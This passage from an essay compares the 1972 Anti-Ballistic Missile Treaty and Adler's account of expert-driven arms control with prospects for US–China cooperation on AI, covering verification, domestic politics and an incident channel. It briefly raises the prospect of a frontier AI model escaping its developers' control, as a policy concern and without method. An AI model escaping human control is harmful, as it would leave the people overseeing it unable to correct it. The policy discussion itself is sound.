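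American experts developed this reasoning in the United States around 1960, and several of them went on to advise or join the Kennedy administration. The US government then based its negotiations with Moscow on their ideas. Soviet leaders were slow to accept these ideas. When Defence Secretary Robert McNamara explained the theory to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in New Jersey in 1967, Kosygin is said to have answered that defence was moral and attack was not. In 1972, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each site.

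In Adler's account, no nuclear war had taken place, so leaders had to act on abstract models of one. Experts also shaped the form that cooperation took. According to a passage copied into a set of reading notes, *Adler emergence of cooperation* (2008), Adler's approach explains why the superpowers thought of cooperation as arms control "in the first place". This should encourage people who worry about AI, because expert ideas about loss of control could have a similar influence even without a real AI catastrophe.

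The arguments about AI and missile shields are similar. The claim about AI is that a lead doesn't make a country safe, because its own model may be the one that escapes. Bessent's belief that the American lead is the best defence is fairly close to Kosygin's view of missile shields.

The main thing missing is a government that has adopted the theory. In Adler's account, a national group of experts first convinced its own government, and the ideas then spread to the rival. The best-known AI dialogues have instead started by building agreement across borders, among people who mostly hold no office. There is plenty of that agreement. The Tsinghua and Brookings experts alone have met 14 times, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay, argues that joint research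 on AI governance intensified under Trump while policy cooperation broke down. More joint papers would probably not have changed what Bessent took to New York.

By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in numbers of long-range missiles, so a freeze on defences didn't lock it into second place. China, by contrast, would be agreeing to limits while its models were still behind American ones.

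Compliance with the treaty was also easier to check, because it restricted launchers and very large radars, which satellites could photograph without either side admitting inspectors. Satellites can photograph a data centre too, but the images don't show what its chips are being used to train. Missile defence was also expensive, of doubtful value and not sold to the public, whereas AI earns money for the companies that would have to limit their work.

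*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), an essay on the same treaty, gives less credit to a shared idea. It argues that there was no solid consensus on what arms control was for, and that successful agreements have tended to serve several purposes at once. People could support the missile-defence treaty because they wanted fewer weapons, a stable balance or an advantage over Moscow. Domestic politics also favoured the treaty. Many Americans had protested against interceptor sites near their cities, and in 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 over the system, so Nixon was bargaining with a system that Congress might have cancelled.

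If this account is right, Washington and Beijing don't need to share a fear of losing control to cooperate, but they do need proposals that people with different fears can support. The incident channel is one, because it suits people who worry about escaped models, hackers or war, and hawks give up nothing by accepting it. A limit on training frontier models would lack that broad support because the leading country would have to give up its advantage. The Americans who cared most about beating Moscow could accept the 1972 treaty, but Dodge and Hochberg's title suggests that those Americans' successors would not accept one on AI.

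Even the missile-defence treaty lasted only until 2002, when the United States withdrew because President George W. Bush wanted defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states.
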